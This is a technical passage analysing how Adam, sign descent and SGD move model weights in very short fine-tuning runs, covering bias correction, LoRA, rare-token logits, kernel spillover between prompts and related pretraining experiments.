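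Part of this imbalance comes from bias correction, which nor criticizes for giving early data more influence than later data and suggests applying only to the second moment. In the example, that would reduce the total to 0.66 learning rates for the first batch and 0.22 for the last. The ratio between them would be smaller, but the model would also be trained much less.

These totals roughly measure how much Adam favours rare gradients. A steady gradient moves a parameter by one learning rate per step. A single isolated gradient moves it by a total of 32 learning rates late in a long run, but by only 1.7 in the five-step run, averaged over the five batches it could be in. Adam therefore amplifies rare gradients only weakly in very short runs, though it amplifies tiny steady gradients at full strength from the first step.

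Occasional large gradients can also have the opposite effect and slow a parameter down. In *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam*, Kim (2026) models a parameter that gets a very large gradient on about one step in 1,000 and small ones otherwise, and shows that it progresses more slowly because each large gradient stays in the second-moment average for many steps. For example, suppose a parameter has had a steady gradient of 1 for a long time, so its steps equal the learning rate, and one batch then gives it a gradient of 100. After 100 more steps, its step size is only 0.32 times the learning rate, and after 1,000 it has recovered only to 0.46 times.

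### LoRA's second step

LoRA's matrix A gets a delayed first gradient in every run that starts with B at zero, as is standard. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) writes out the gradients for a single input x. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and s LoRA's scaling constant:

- gradient of B: s × d × (Ax)ᵀ
- gradient of A: s × (Bᵀd) × xᵀ

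The first step moves only B, changing each entry by one learning rate, say 5 × 10⁻⁵. On the second step, A has a nonzero gradient for the first time, and each term in that gradient has an entry of B as a factor.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each entry of A's gradient is a sum of 4,096 terms, one for each output of the layer, so its size depends on whether the terms have the same sign. The sum is typically about 0.5% of an entry of B's gradient if the signs are random, and closer to 30% if they are all the same. With a single input and an unchanged d, they are all the same, because the first step moved every entry of B against its own gradient. A batch with many different tokens should fall in between.

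The size of A's gradient hardly affects Adam's update. The gradient arrives on step 2, and Adam moves A's entries by 0.74 learning rates, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, before accounting for epsilon. Suppose B's gradients are around 10⁻⁴ and A's are 0.5% of that, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Epsilon then reduces the move only to 0.72 learning rates. SGD would move A by 0.5% as much as B. *Beyond Zero Initialization* makes the same contrast for wide networks, where Adam's normalization keeps the updates of both matrices at an ordinary size and SGD's rule does not.

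A's steps then get larger. If d stays the same, B grows by one learning rate per step, and A's gradient grows in proportion to B. Adam's next three steps for A are 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90 learning rates. By the fifth step, A has moved a total of 3.3 learning rates, compared with 5 for B.

But a move of a given size has less effect in A than in B. With the usual random start, A's entries are typically about 0.009 for a layer of this width, so a move of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ changes a typical entry by 0.4%. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) points out that while B is very small, changes in A have a negligible effect on the product BA. So in the first few steps, most of the change in the product comes from B.

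### Words that never appear

Full fine-tuning also trains the model's output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, and multiplies it by each row to get that token's score, or logit. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. Ten short examples may contain only a few hundred different tokens, so the great majority of the vocabulary never appears.

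These absent tokens still get a gradient. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the gradient for a row is (p − 1)h if its token is the correct one and ph if it is not, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. For a token that is never correct, p may be one in a million or less, so the gradient is tiny. But at each position in the text, the gradients of all the incorrect tokens point in the direction of h.

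SGD moves each of these rows in proportion to p, so the row for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ moves a thousandth as far as the row for one with a probability of 10⁻³. On the first step, Adam moves every entry of both rows by the full learning rate. When all the examples are in one batch, the gradients are tiny but change little from step to step, so Adam's later steps are nearly as large.

If the entries of h have a typical size of 1, the many small moves in a first step at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ together lower the logit of every absent token by about 0.16 for that same hidden state. Five steps would lower it by about 0.8. For an unrelated hidden state, the moves mostly cancel, and each step lowers the logit by about 0.003. With many positions in the batch, the drop depends on how much their hidden states agree in sign, so 0.16 is near the upper end.

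Kar (2026) proves an exact version of this in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, for a toy model with only one adjustable logit per token. Under sign descent, the logit of a token that never occurs falls by exactly the learning rate at each step, however improbable the token already is. Under SGD, it falls by the learning rate times the token's probability, so the decrease shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

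A fall in logits does not necessarily change any predictions. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount has no effect. Kar notes that this holds for training as a whole if there is no weight decay and the output matrix is separate from the input vectors, as it is in Llama-2. A drop shared only by the absent tokens does change the probabilities, because it lowers those tokens relative to the ones in the examples. The effect is modest when the absent tokens already had little probability. If they had 1% between them at some position, a drop of 0.8 would reduce that to about 0.45%, with the other logits unchanged.

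SGD cannot produce an overall shift of this kind because, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show, the gradients add up to zero across the vocabulary. The correct token's large gradient balances the small, opposite gradients of all the other tokens, so SGD never moves the average of the rows. Adam's division removes this balance. With one position in the batch, the first step moves one row towards h and the other 31,999 away from it, each by the same amount per entry.

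Epsilon keeps this from extending to the least probable tokens. If the entries of h are around 1, an absent token's gradient is about the size of its average probability over the batch, so tokens with probabilities well below 10⁻⁸ barely move. A chat model is often very confident about the next token, so many absent tokens could have probabilities that low. The threshold depends on epsilon, which people do change. For example, nor reports an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰ in a community project to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, and 10⁻¹⁸ in the language model RWKV-7.

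A token that appears in only one batch gets a rare upward gradient from that batch and tiny, steady downward gradients from the others, and with Adam the two can matter about equally. In Kar's toy model, trained with Adam for five steps on five different batches, a token in the first batch ends with its logit 3.0 learning rates higher, because the second moment stays large and shrinks the small downward updates that follow. If the token is in the last batch, its logit falls by a full learning rate on each of the first four steps and then rises by 0.5, ending 3.5 learning rates lower even though the model has just trained on it. That is still a smaller drop than for tokens that never appear, whose logits fall by 5 learning rates.

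Kar finds that the same imbalance causes a lasting bias in long runs. For RMSProp, which is Adam without gradient averaging, he proves that if a token appears at regular intervals of three or more steps, the model's probability for it settles below its true frequency. With β₂ at 0.999, the probability settles at 77% of the true frequency for a token that appears every 1,000 steps, and at 22% for one that appears every 5,000 steps. With β₂ at 0.95, intervals of only 20 and 100 steps produce the same biases, and Kar warns that a substantial share of the vocabulary can be that rare when fine-tuning with small batches. A lower learning rate only slows the approach to the biased probability.

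## How far a five-step run can move a large model

Adam moves each parameter only a tiny amount per step, but a model like Llama-2-7b-Chat has seven billion parameters. We can estimate the total movement over five full steps using Qi and colleagues' learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### The length of the move

A parameter with a steady gradient moves by 5 × 10⁻⁵ per step and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the run, which is about the most any parameter can move. The length of the whole move is the square root of the sum of the squared individual moves, so if all N parameters move by the same amount, it is √N times one parameter's move. For seven billion parameters, √N is about 83,700, so the model moves about 4.2 per step and at most about 21 over the run. If a typical weight has a magnitude of 0.02, the full set of weights has a length of about 1,670, and the run moves the weights by at most about 1.25% of that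 length.

This assumes that nearly every parameter has a non-zero gradient and that the trainer stores the weights in high precision, since 16-bit storage can round away steps this small. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of parameters had non-zero gradients at each step when they trained chat models of up to seven billion parameters with reinforcement learning.

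How far the model moves depends little on whether the gradients carry any information. Even if they are pure noise, a parameter typically ends up 2.6 learning rates from its starting point, and the whole model still moves a distance of about 11 in parameter space.

If the gradient has a length of 1, SGD at the same learning rate moves the model only 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in five steps, about 84,000 times less than Adam. Using the same learning rate is unfair to SGD, though. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) searched learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² for SGD and from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Adam. At 10⁻², SGD would move our model 0.05 in five steps. To match the length of Adam's steps, SGD would need a learning rate of 4.2.

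Pretraining shows a similar mismatch. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a layer's weights were typically 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as its gradient. At those ratios, SGD would need a learning rate between 2.5 and 250 to match Adam's step in our example, which is 0.25% of the weights' length. The paper attributes the small gradients partly to large batches, so the ratio could be lower when fine-tuning on ten examples.

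### Why direction matters more than distance

For a small move, the change in the loss is roughly each parameter's gradient times its move, added up over all the parameters. A sign step moves every parameter against its gradient, so every term lowers the loss:

change in loss ≈ −α (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

To first order, a sign descent step of size α lowers the loss at least as much as any other step that moves each parameter by at most α. For this reason, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, treat sign descent as steepest descent with distance measured by the largest change in any one parameter.

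If every parameter moved just as far but a coin flip decided each direction, the step would still be 4.2 long, but on average it would not change the loss, because the increases and decreases would cancel. A typical random step changes the loss, up or down, by α times the gradient's length, which is 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a gradient of length 1. If the parameters' individual gradients follow a normal distribution, the sign step lowers the loss by 3.3, about 67,000 times as much.

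The best possible step of length 4.2 follows the gradient exactly and lowers the loss by 4.2. The sign step lowers it by about 0.8 times as much. For normally distributed gradients, the exact factor is √(2/π). This factor appears in Li, Dong and Lin (2025), *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm*, as a bound on the sum of absolute gradients relative to their length.

The loss cannot always fall by 3.3 in one step. If it is an average over tokens, a loss of 3.3 corresponds to a probability of about 4% per token. A model that already does better starts with a loss below 3.3, and the loss cannot go below zero. In that case, either the real gradient is smaller or less evenly spread than assumed here, or the first-order estimate becomes inaccurate before the end of the first step.

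Balles and colleagues give a bound that includes the curvature of the loss:

change in loss ≤ −α (|g₁| + … + |g_N|) + ½ α² C

Here C measures how quickly the gradients can change during a sign step. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so a step that is too large can raise the loss. In the worst case, C is N times the curvature constant for ordinary gradient descent. C is much smaller if only a few directions are steep and they roughly align with individual parameters. Balles and colleagues cite studies that found both properties, to some degree, in neural networks.

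Agreement between signs also matters within a layer, which multiplies its weights by n inputs and adds up the results. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, explain that this sum grows in proportion to n if the weight changes line up with the inputs, and to √n if they are unrelated. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the difference is a factor of 64. They trained a model of that width with Adam and measured how well the weights aligned with the inputs, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Alignment started at 0.5 and stayed below about 0.8 in the feed-forward layers. Their measure covers the whole weight matrix, including its random starting values, so the updates alone may be better aligned.

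At the same learning rate, LoRA changes a layer's outputs much less than full fine-tuning does. For a layer with 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, trained on a single input, the first step of full fine-tuning changes each output for that input by about 0.16. LoRA with rank 8 and a scaling constant of 2 changes each by only about 0.0004, because the updated matrix B has only eight inputs, each smaller than 1. People often use higher learning rates with LoRA, which recovers some of the difference. Malladi and colleagues tried LoRA learning rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁴, eight times their maximum for full fine-tuning.

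### When a few parameters hold most of the gradient

The figure of 0.8 depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the parameters. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, measure this with the gradient's density:

φ(g) = (|g₁| + … + |g_N|)² / (N × (g₁² + … + g_N²))

The density is 1 if all the gradients are the same size and 1/N if only one is non-zero. Its square root is the first-order loss reduction from a sign step, as a fraction of the reduction from the best step of the same length:

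| Sizes of the gradients | Density | Fraction of the best reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1 |
| Normally distributed | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1% are 100 times larger than the rest | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| One parameter holds almost everything | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000012 |

In the third row, 99% of a sign step's squared length comes from the parameters with small gradients. Those parameters contribute half of the reduction in the loss, compared with only 1% under SGD. The fourth row assumes that the other gradients are tiny but well above epsilon. If they were below epsilon, the step would be shorter and less wasteful.

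Actual gradients seem to be fairly dense. Bernstein and colleagues computed the full-dataset gradient at every epoch while training a small image classifier, and found it dense throughout. Li and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and two image classifiers, the sum of the gradient's absolute values stayed proportional to √N times its length, as it would if the density were steady. However, all of these networks were training on large datasets, and the gradient from ten examples could be more concentrated. Balles and colleagues warn that the density can fall to 1/N even on a simple quadratic loss, so it has to be measured along the training path. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the lowest density along that path in its theoretical comparison.

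Density also affects which optimizer is likely to make faster progress. Bernstein and colleagues argue that if the gradient is more concentrated than the curvature, a sign step can do harm by moving many parameters with small gradients in high-curvature directions. Sign steps help when a few parameters have extremely noisy gradients, because the noise can't make those parameters move further than the others. *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that the advantage over SGD is largest when the noise is sparse or very uneven.

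### How training on one prompt changes another

The reduction in the loss is measured only on the training examples. To see what happens on other prompts, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on prompt x, such as the log-odds that its reply begins with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". Suppose the trainer takes one sign step on a different prompt, x′.

The gradient of the loss for each parameter is χ times the gradient of f(x′), where χ is how fast the loss changes as f(x′) changes. The sign step moves the parameter by the learning rate, against the sign of that product. Multiplying each move by the gradient of f(x) and adding up gives the formula of Malladi and colleagues:

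change in f(x) ≈ −α sign(χ) K(x, x′)

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ × sign(∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ)

K is called a kernel, a function that describes how strongly training on one input affects the output on another. The corresponding formula for SGD is

change in f(x) ≈ −α χ Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ × ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

SGD's effect is proportional to the size of χ, while the sign step's effect doesn't depend on it. If the model already begins its reply to x′ with the wanted word 99% of the time, χ is −0.01, and SGD has a hundredth of the effect it would have if the model almost never began with that word.

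The sign step also ignores how strongly each parameter affects the training prompt. Take a model with two parameters, where f has these gradients:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt x′ | 1 | 0.001 |
| Other prompt x | 0.001 | 1 |

SGD moves mainly the first parameter, so the output on the other prompt changes only 0.2% as much as the output on the training prompt. A sign step moves both parameters equally, and the two outputs change by the same amount. If the tiny gradient in the top row were −0.001, the sign step would change the other prompt's output by almost as much, but in the opposite direction.

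In a large model, the result depends on how often the signs agree. Suppose the gradients of f(x) are normally distributed with a total length of 1, and whether a parameter's signs agree is unrelated to the size of its gradient. If half the signs agree, the contributions nearly cancel, and one step typically changes the log-odds by only about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If 55% agree, the change is 0.33 per step, or about 1.7 over five steps if nothing else changes. That would raise the probability of "Sure" from 1% to about 5%. A modest overlap between two prompts could therefore let training on one noticeably affect the other.

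SGD steps also cause this kind of spillover. If the gradients for the two prompts are normally distributed and correlated across parameters, a sign step has 0.8 times the effect of an SGD step of the same length on both prompts, so the effect on the other prompt is the same fraction of the effect on the training prompt with either optimizer. Sign steps cause more spillover than SGD when the gradients are uneven in size, as in the two-parameter example, and the signs of the tiny gradients are related to the other prompt's gradients. If those signs are effectively random, their contributions mostly cancel.

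### Where the formula stops holding

The kernel formula holds only if the output changes approximately in proportion to the changes in the parameters (linearization) and the gradients of f stay roughly as they were before training (fixed features). Malladi and colleagues derive it for only one example at a time. With ten examples in a batch, their effects on another prompt add up under SGD, but Adam's first step uses the sign of the summed gradient, so summing the ten separate kernels does not give the step's actual effect.

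Malladi and colleagues prove that both approximations hold for very wide networks if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task with a suitable prompt. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink with the remaining error, because a sign step doesn't get smaller by itself when χ shrinks. Training a chat model to comply with requests it almost always refuses is nearly the opposite situation, so this theorem gives little reason to expect the approximations to hold there.

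They tested the approximations on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, using 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. (Pure sign descent was about as accurate as Adam on these tasks, which supports using it as a stand-in.) One test took the weights after fine-tuning and calculated what the model would have predicted if its output had changed in a straight line from the pretrained model. These are the accuracies for two tasks with 16 examples per label:

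| Task | Pretrained | Straight-line prediction | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 79.0% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 48.1% | 43.6% | 56.8% |

The approximation captures nearly all the improvement on SST-2, but on MNLI it predicts that fine-tuning would make the model worse. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met the paper's criteria for kernel behaviour, which include recovering at least half of the improvement. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds for these criteria by hand. They suggest awkward prompts explain several of the failures, including one on a question-sorting task whose prompt added only a colon.

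These runs used two labels with 16 examples each and lasted about 1,000 steps. A five-step run moves each parameter much less, which should make the approximations more accurate. But a seven-billion-parameter model has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-base, and when the changes to those parameters all push the output in the same direction, even one step may be too large for a straight-line estimate to be accurate.

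The approximation is more reliable when the model stays close to its pretrained weights. To keep it there, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty on the squared distance from those weights. For gradient descent with a squared-error loss, they prove a limit on how far the weights can move under this penalty, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the limit they prove grows in proportion to training time. But a strong penalty can hurt performance on the new task by preventing the model from changing enough to learn it.

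## Pretraining experiments on sign, magnitude and rare words

The estimates for a five-step run treat Adam as sign descent. Researchers have tested this approximation mostly by training language models from scratch with optimizers that keep only some of Adam's parts.

### Removing the noise

SGD usually trains transformers much more slowly than Adam, even at its best learning rate. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues attributed this gap to noise. In their explanation, an occasional batch of text gives a gradient far from the average, and SGD takes a very large step, while Adam's division keeps the step to an ordinary size. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) by removing the noise. They trained each model with larger and larger batches, up to the entire dataset, and searched for the best learning rate at each batch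 size. Two of the models were small transformers trained to predict newspaper and Wikipedia text.

Larger batches widened the gap between Adam and SGD, though they should have closed it if noise were the cause. SGD made about the same progress per step at most batch sizes, while Adam reached a given loss in fewer steps as the batches grew.

Kunstner and colleagues then tested which part of Adam was responsible for its advantage over SGD. Normalized gradient descent rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length but keeps its direction. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, which also changes the direction. They ran both with momentum, a decaying sum of past updates that plays a similar role to Adam's first moment. With small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. With the whole dataset in each batch, it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam, did better than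 normalized gradient descent, and beat Adam on some tasks. So without noise, most of Adam's advantage seems to come from moving parameters by equal amounts, and less from controlling the step's overall length.

Fine-tuning on ten examples in one batch resembles these full-batch runs, because no parameter's gradient changes sign merely because a new batch has arrived.

The resemblance only applies to the loss on the ten examples, though. Suppose a parameter's gradient varies from one example to the next with a standard deviation ten times its mean. If the noise is normally distributed, the average over ten examples has the same sign as the average over all possible examples only 62% of the time. With an average over the 26,520 sequences in the newspaper dataset, the two signs would practically always agree. Sign descent on ten examples can therefore fit those ten efficiently while changing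 many parameters in ways that are specific to them.

### Signed momentum against Adam

Later studies mostly use Signum. Like Adam, it keeps a running average of the gradients, but it moves each parameter by exactly the learning rate, in the direction opposite to the sign of that average. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared Signum with Adam, SGD and two other optimizers on models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Signum matched Adam in the lowest loss it reached and in how well it tolerated a badly chosen learning rate, while SGD was worse on both.

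*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) found a small gap that remained after careful tuning. Orvieto and Gower trained over 1,300 language models, tuning both the learning rate and the decay rates of the running averages. The table gives their results for models with 160 million parameters trained on 3.2 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

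| Optimizer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.9 |
| Signum | 23.2 |
| RMSprop (no averaging of gradients) | 27.0 |
| Sign descent without momentum | 36.8 |
| SGD, clipping the whole gradient | 37.8 |
| SGD | 53.6 |

Signum closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. However, the SGD in the last row doesn't use gradient clipping, and nearly all language-model training does. Measured from clipped SGD, Signum closes 91% of the gap. Without momentum, sign descent barely improves on clipped SGD, so momentum is as important here as the sign. Adam reached Signum's final perplexity with three quarters of the training budget.

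The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 tokens, and at that length Orvieto and Gower found a gap of about 0.7, half the gap they found at 2,048 tokens.

Orvieto and Gower attributed the remaining gap between Adam and Signum to gradient noise. They studied Adam with equal decay rates, which performed at or near the best in most of their tests. With this setting, Adam's update is exactly Signum's update scaled by the variance factor that Balles and Hennig described. Replacing the variance estimate with a small constant gave little or no improvement over Signum, so Adam's advantage seems to come from shortening the steps of parameters whose gradients are noisy at the time. A five-step run on one fixed batch has no sampling noise, so this difference should matter much less there.

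They also varied epsilon. Perplexity stayed between 21.6 and 21.9 for every value they tried from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and rose to 23.3 at 10⁻³. An epsilon of 10⁻⁶ largely stops Adam from amplifying gradients well below that value, so this amplification evidently contributes little to pretraining.

Normalization also matters more in some parts of the network than in others. Zhao and colleagues replaced Adam's separate second moment for each parameter with a single one for each layer. This worked badly until they gave each token's row of the output matrix its own second moment, which recovered most of Adam's performance. The results were nearly as good when they kept this scheme only for the output matrix and the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals inside the network, and trained everything else with SGD. Performance suffered when they instead used SGD for just the output matrix and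 LayerNorm.

In another test, Zhao and colleagues estimated each layer's second moment from 1,000 batches before training, then froze it everywhere except in the output matrix and LayerNorm. This also worked about as well as updating it throughout training. Most of the network's weight matrices therefore need a sensible learning rate for the layer, but gain little from a separate one for each parameter. LoRA runs usually freeze both the output matrix and LayerNorm, so they don't train the parts of the model where normalization helps pretraining most.

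### How noise brings gradient size back

Sign descent discards the gradient's size on each batch, but over many noisy batches the size reappears in the parameter's average movement. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, base their analysis on this effect. Let μ be a parameter's true gradient, σ the standard deviation of its gradient across single examples, and B the number of examples in a batch. If the noise is normally distributed and much larger than the true gradient, the average sign is

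√(2/π) × √B × μ/σ

For example, if μ is 1% of σ and the batch size is 64, the average sign is 0.064. The parameter moves by a full learning rate on every step, but most of these moves cancel, so its net progress is about 6% of a learning rate per step. If the true gradient doubles, the net progress doubles too. Progress levels off at one learning rate per step only when the batch is large enough for the sign to be right almost every time. So over a long, noisy run, even pure sign descent responds to the gradient's size relative to the noise.

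Wang and colleagues use this to predict the loss in a linear regression problem with a few features that vary a lot and a long tail of features that hardly vary. SGD learns the tail slowly because its gradients are small. Sign descent in effect divides each gradient by its noise. The noise is also smaller in the tail, so sign descent learns the tail faster than SGD does. But it takes longer to recover from errors that noise introduced earlier in the run.

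On hard problems, where much of what the model has to learn is in the tail, sign descent learns faster and so makes better use of data than SGD. In one example, the theory predicts that 100 times as much data cuts the excess loss (the amount above the minimum) by a factor of 12 with sign descent and 4 with SGD. On easier problems, both methods use data equally well, but sign descent can use larger batches. In one such example, 100 times as much data raises the number of steps needed by a factor of 40 with SGD and 6 with sign descent.

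These gains depend on the noise being smaller for features that vary less, and on each feature corresponding to a single parameter. When Wang and colleagues broke either condition in simulations, the advantage shrank. They also tested the formula on a language model with about 100 million parameters. After fitting it to loss curves at batch sizes of 64 and 128, they could accurately predict the curve at 256 for both Adam and sign descent.

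The analysis assumes new examples on every step, and it applies only after an initial phase in which many gradients are large relative to the noise and their parameters move by about the full learning rate each step. Taking five steps on one fixed batch is much more like that initial phase, because there is no sampling noise.

### Rare words

Some tokens appear far more often than others. In most text, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) argues that this imbalance is a key reason Adam outperforms SGD on text.

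One experiment trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. Adam reduced the loss on all ten groups. SGD made little or no progress on the rare tokens, and after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training. Because rare tokens together make up so much of the text, this also slowed the fall in average loss.

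To check that imbalance was the cause, they introduced it into handwritten digit recognition, a task that SGD normally handles well. They kept the original ten classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam made progress on both groups. The barcodes themselves were not the obstacle, because gradient descent reached negligible error within 200 steps when they trained on the barcoded images alone, so that every class was equally rare.

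Other tests support the same explanation. On photographs, SGD and Adam performed similarly when the classes were balanced, but a gap appeared when class sizes followed Zipf's law. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss consistently helped SGD, as long as the extra weight was moderate. In a transformer with all but the output layer frozen, sign descent behaved much like Adam across common and rare words, while normalizing the gradient's overall length had a smaller effect.

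A simplified calculation shows why SGD learns rare words slowly. Suppose each word has its own single parameter and the same bowl-shaped loss. Averaging the loss over the data multiplies each word's loss, and therefore its gradient, by the word's frequency. The most common word limits the learning rate, because its parameter overshoots if the rate is too high. At the learning rate that solves the most common word in one step, a word 1,000 times rarer needs 693 steps to get halfway to its solution. With sign descent, both words progress at the same speed, because frequency doesn't change the gradient's sign.

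Kunstner and colleagues prove a version of this for the loss that language models use. Their setting has c words, each with its own input. The weights start at zero, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. After time t, the loss on a word with frequency π is:

- gradient descent: roughly proportional to 1/(πt), once t is large
- sign descent: log(1 + (c − 1)e⁻²ᵗ)

(The paper prints e⁻ᶜᵗ in the second formula, but its equations give e⁻²ᵗ, because the correct word's logit rises by t and every other logit falls by t.) Under gradient descent, a word's frequency multiplies all its rates of change, so a word half as common takes exactly twice as long to reach any given loss. The formula for sign descent does not contain the frequency.

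Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is oversimplified and favours sign descent, because each word's input lies along its own axis. In a real transformer, the hidden states for different words overlap. The theorem also does not cover large steps, since a single enormous step would solve this problem. In the theorem, the loss on every word falls from the start, but if the model has a bias term (an adjustable constant for each word), the loss on rare words rises at first.

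Class imbalance alone does not slow gradient descent. If all inputs are perpendicular to one another, including those from the same class, gradient descent learns rare and common classes equally fast. The slowdown occurs only when inputs share directions, as they do in transformers.

Word frequencies are much less unbalanced in ten fine-tuning examples than in a large body of text. The examples might contain a few hundred different tokens, with the most common appearing perhaps fifty times as often as the rarest. A pretrained model also predicts many common words well already, which shrinks their gradients and narrows the imbalance further. So word frequency probably explains less of the difference between Adam and SGD here than in pretraining.

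### Vocabulary size and the length of the run

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how the number of training steps grows with vocabulary size when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that most words are rare. Their model predicts each token from the one before it and is trained with a squared-error loss. To reduce the excess loss to a small fraction ε of its starting value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as d¹⁻ᵋ, where d is the vocabulary size. For sign descent, the number grows only as √d.

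For a vocabulary of 32,000 words, their equations predict that gradient descent needs about 3,800 steps to remove 90% of the excess loss, while sign descent at its best learning rate needs about 200. Runs on real web text with a vocabulary of this size came close to these predictions. Sign descent's advantage depends on word frequencies following Zipf's law. If they fell off much faster, as 1/k² for the kth most common word, a larger vocabulary would still slow sign descent but would no longer slow gradient descent.

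In a very short run, gradient descent does better instead. After five steps with 32,000 words, the same equations give a reduction of about a third for gradient descent and less than 5% for sign descent. Gradient descent fits the few most common words almost immediately. Sign descent moves the parameters for every word by the same amount, so it needs a tiny learning rate to avoid overshooting on the thousands of rare ones. A method that is far better over hundreds of steps can therefore be worse over five, although both methods start from zero in this model, unlike in fine-tuning.

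Adam can also learn rare words quickly but inaccurately, because of the lasting bias that Kar describes. A related problem is that the average token vector drifts under Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's modified optimizer, Coupled Adam, prevents this drift by using the average second moment across the vocabulary for every token. But Zhao and colleagues got worse results when the whole output layer shared a single second moment, so sharing may also hurt performance.

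### From thousands of steps to five

All of these language-model experiments tuned the learning rate for a low final loss. Zhao and colleagues' shortest runs lasted 25,000 steps, including 2,500 of warm-up. An effect that lasts only a few steps can easily disappear by the end of such a run. For example, leaving out bias correction greatly enlarges the first few steps at Adam's default decay rates, but Orvieto and Gower found that it makes almost no difference to the final perplexity.

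One task in Kunstner and colleagues' 2023 experiments comes closest to a short fine-tuning run. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, to answer questions about passages of text, using 60 full-batch steps. Adam again outperformed gradient descent. But each step used 87,680 question–answer pairs, and they measured performance only on that task. None of these experiments measured how models respond to unrelated requests, which can differ even between two models that fit the same ten examples equally well.

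## Fine-tuning experiments that alter or replace Adam

Fine-tuning lets researchers change one part of Adam and repeat the run from the same pretrained model. They have removed bias correction, discarded gradient sizes and replaced Adam with plain SGD. Most of these runs lasted hundreds of steps, and the usual measure was a score on the trained task, so they provide more evidence about whether learning needs Adam's equal-sized updates than about what else those updates do to a model.

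### Leaving out bias correction

Google released the language model BERT in 2018 with a version of Adam that had no bias correction, and widely used libraries copied that version. Users found that fine-tuning the large version of BERT on small datasets with the same settings could produce a good model or a useless one, depending on the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of the new output layer.

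In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of restoring Adam's bias correction. They fine-tuned BERT-Large with and without it on four datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples, using 50 random seeds for each. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, 48% of the runs without the correction ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction made results vary much less from seed to seed across the four datasets.

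Apart from a small effect of epsilon, leaving out the correction multiplies every parameter's step by the same factor. The model moves too far on each step, but in the same direction. The first step is 3.16 times too large, and the factor doubles before it starts to fall:

| Step | Size of the uncorrected step, relative to the corrected one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 |
| 12 | 6.57 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 234 | 2.19 |
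| 1,000 | 1.26 |
| 4,000 | 1.01 |

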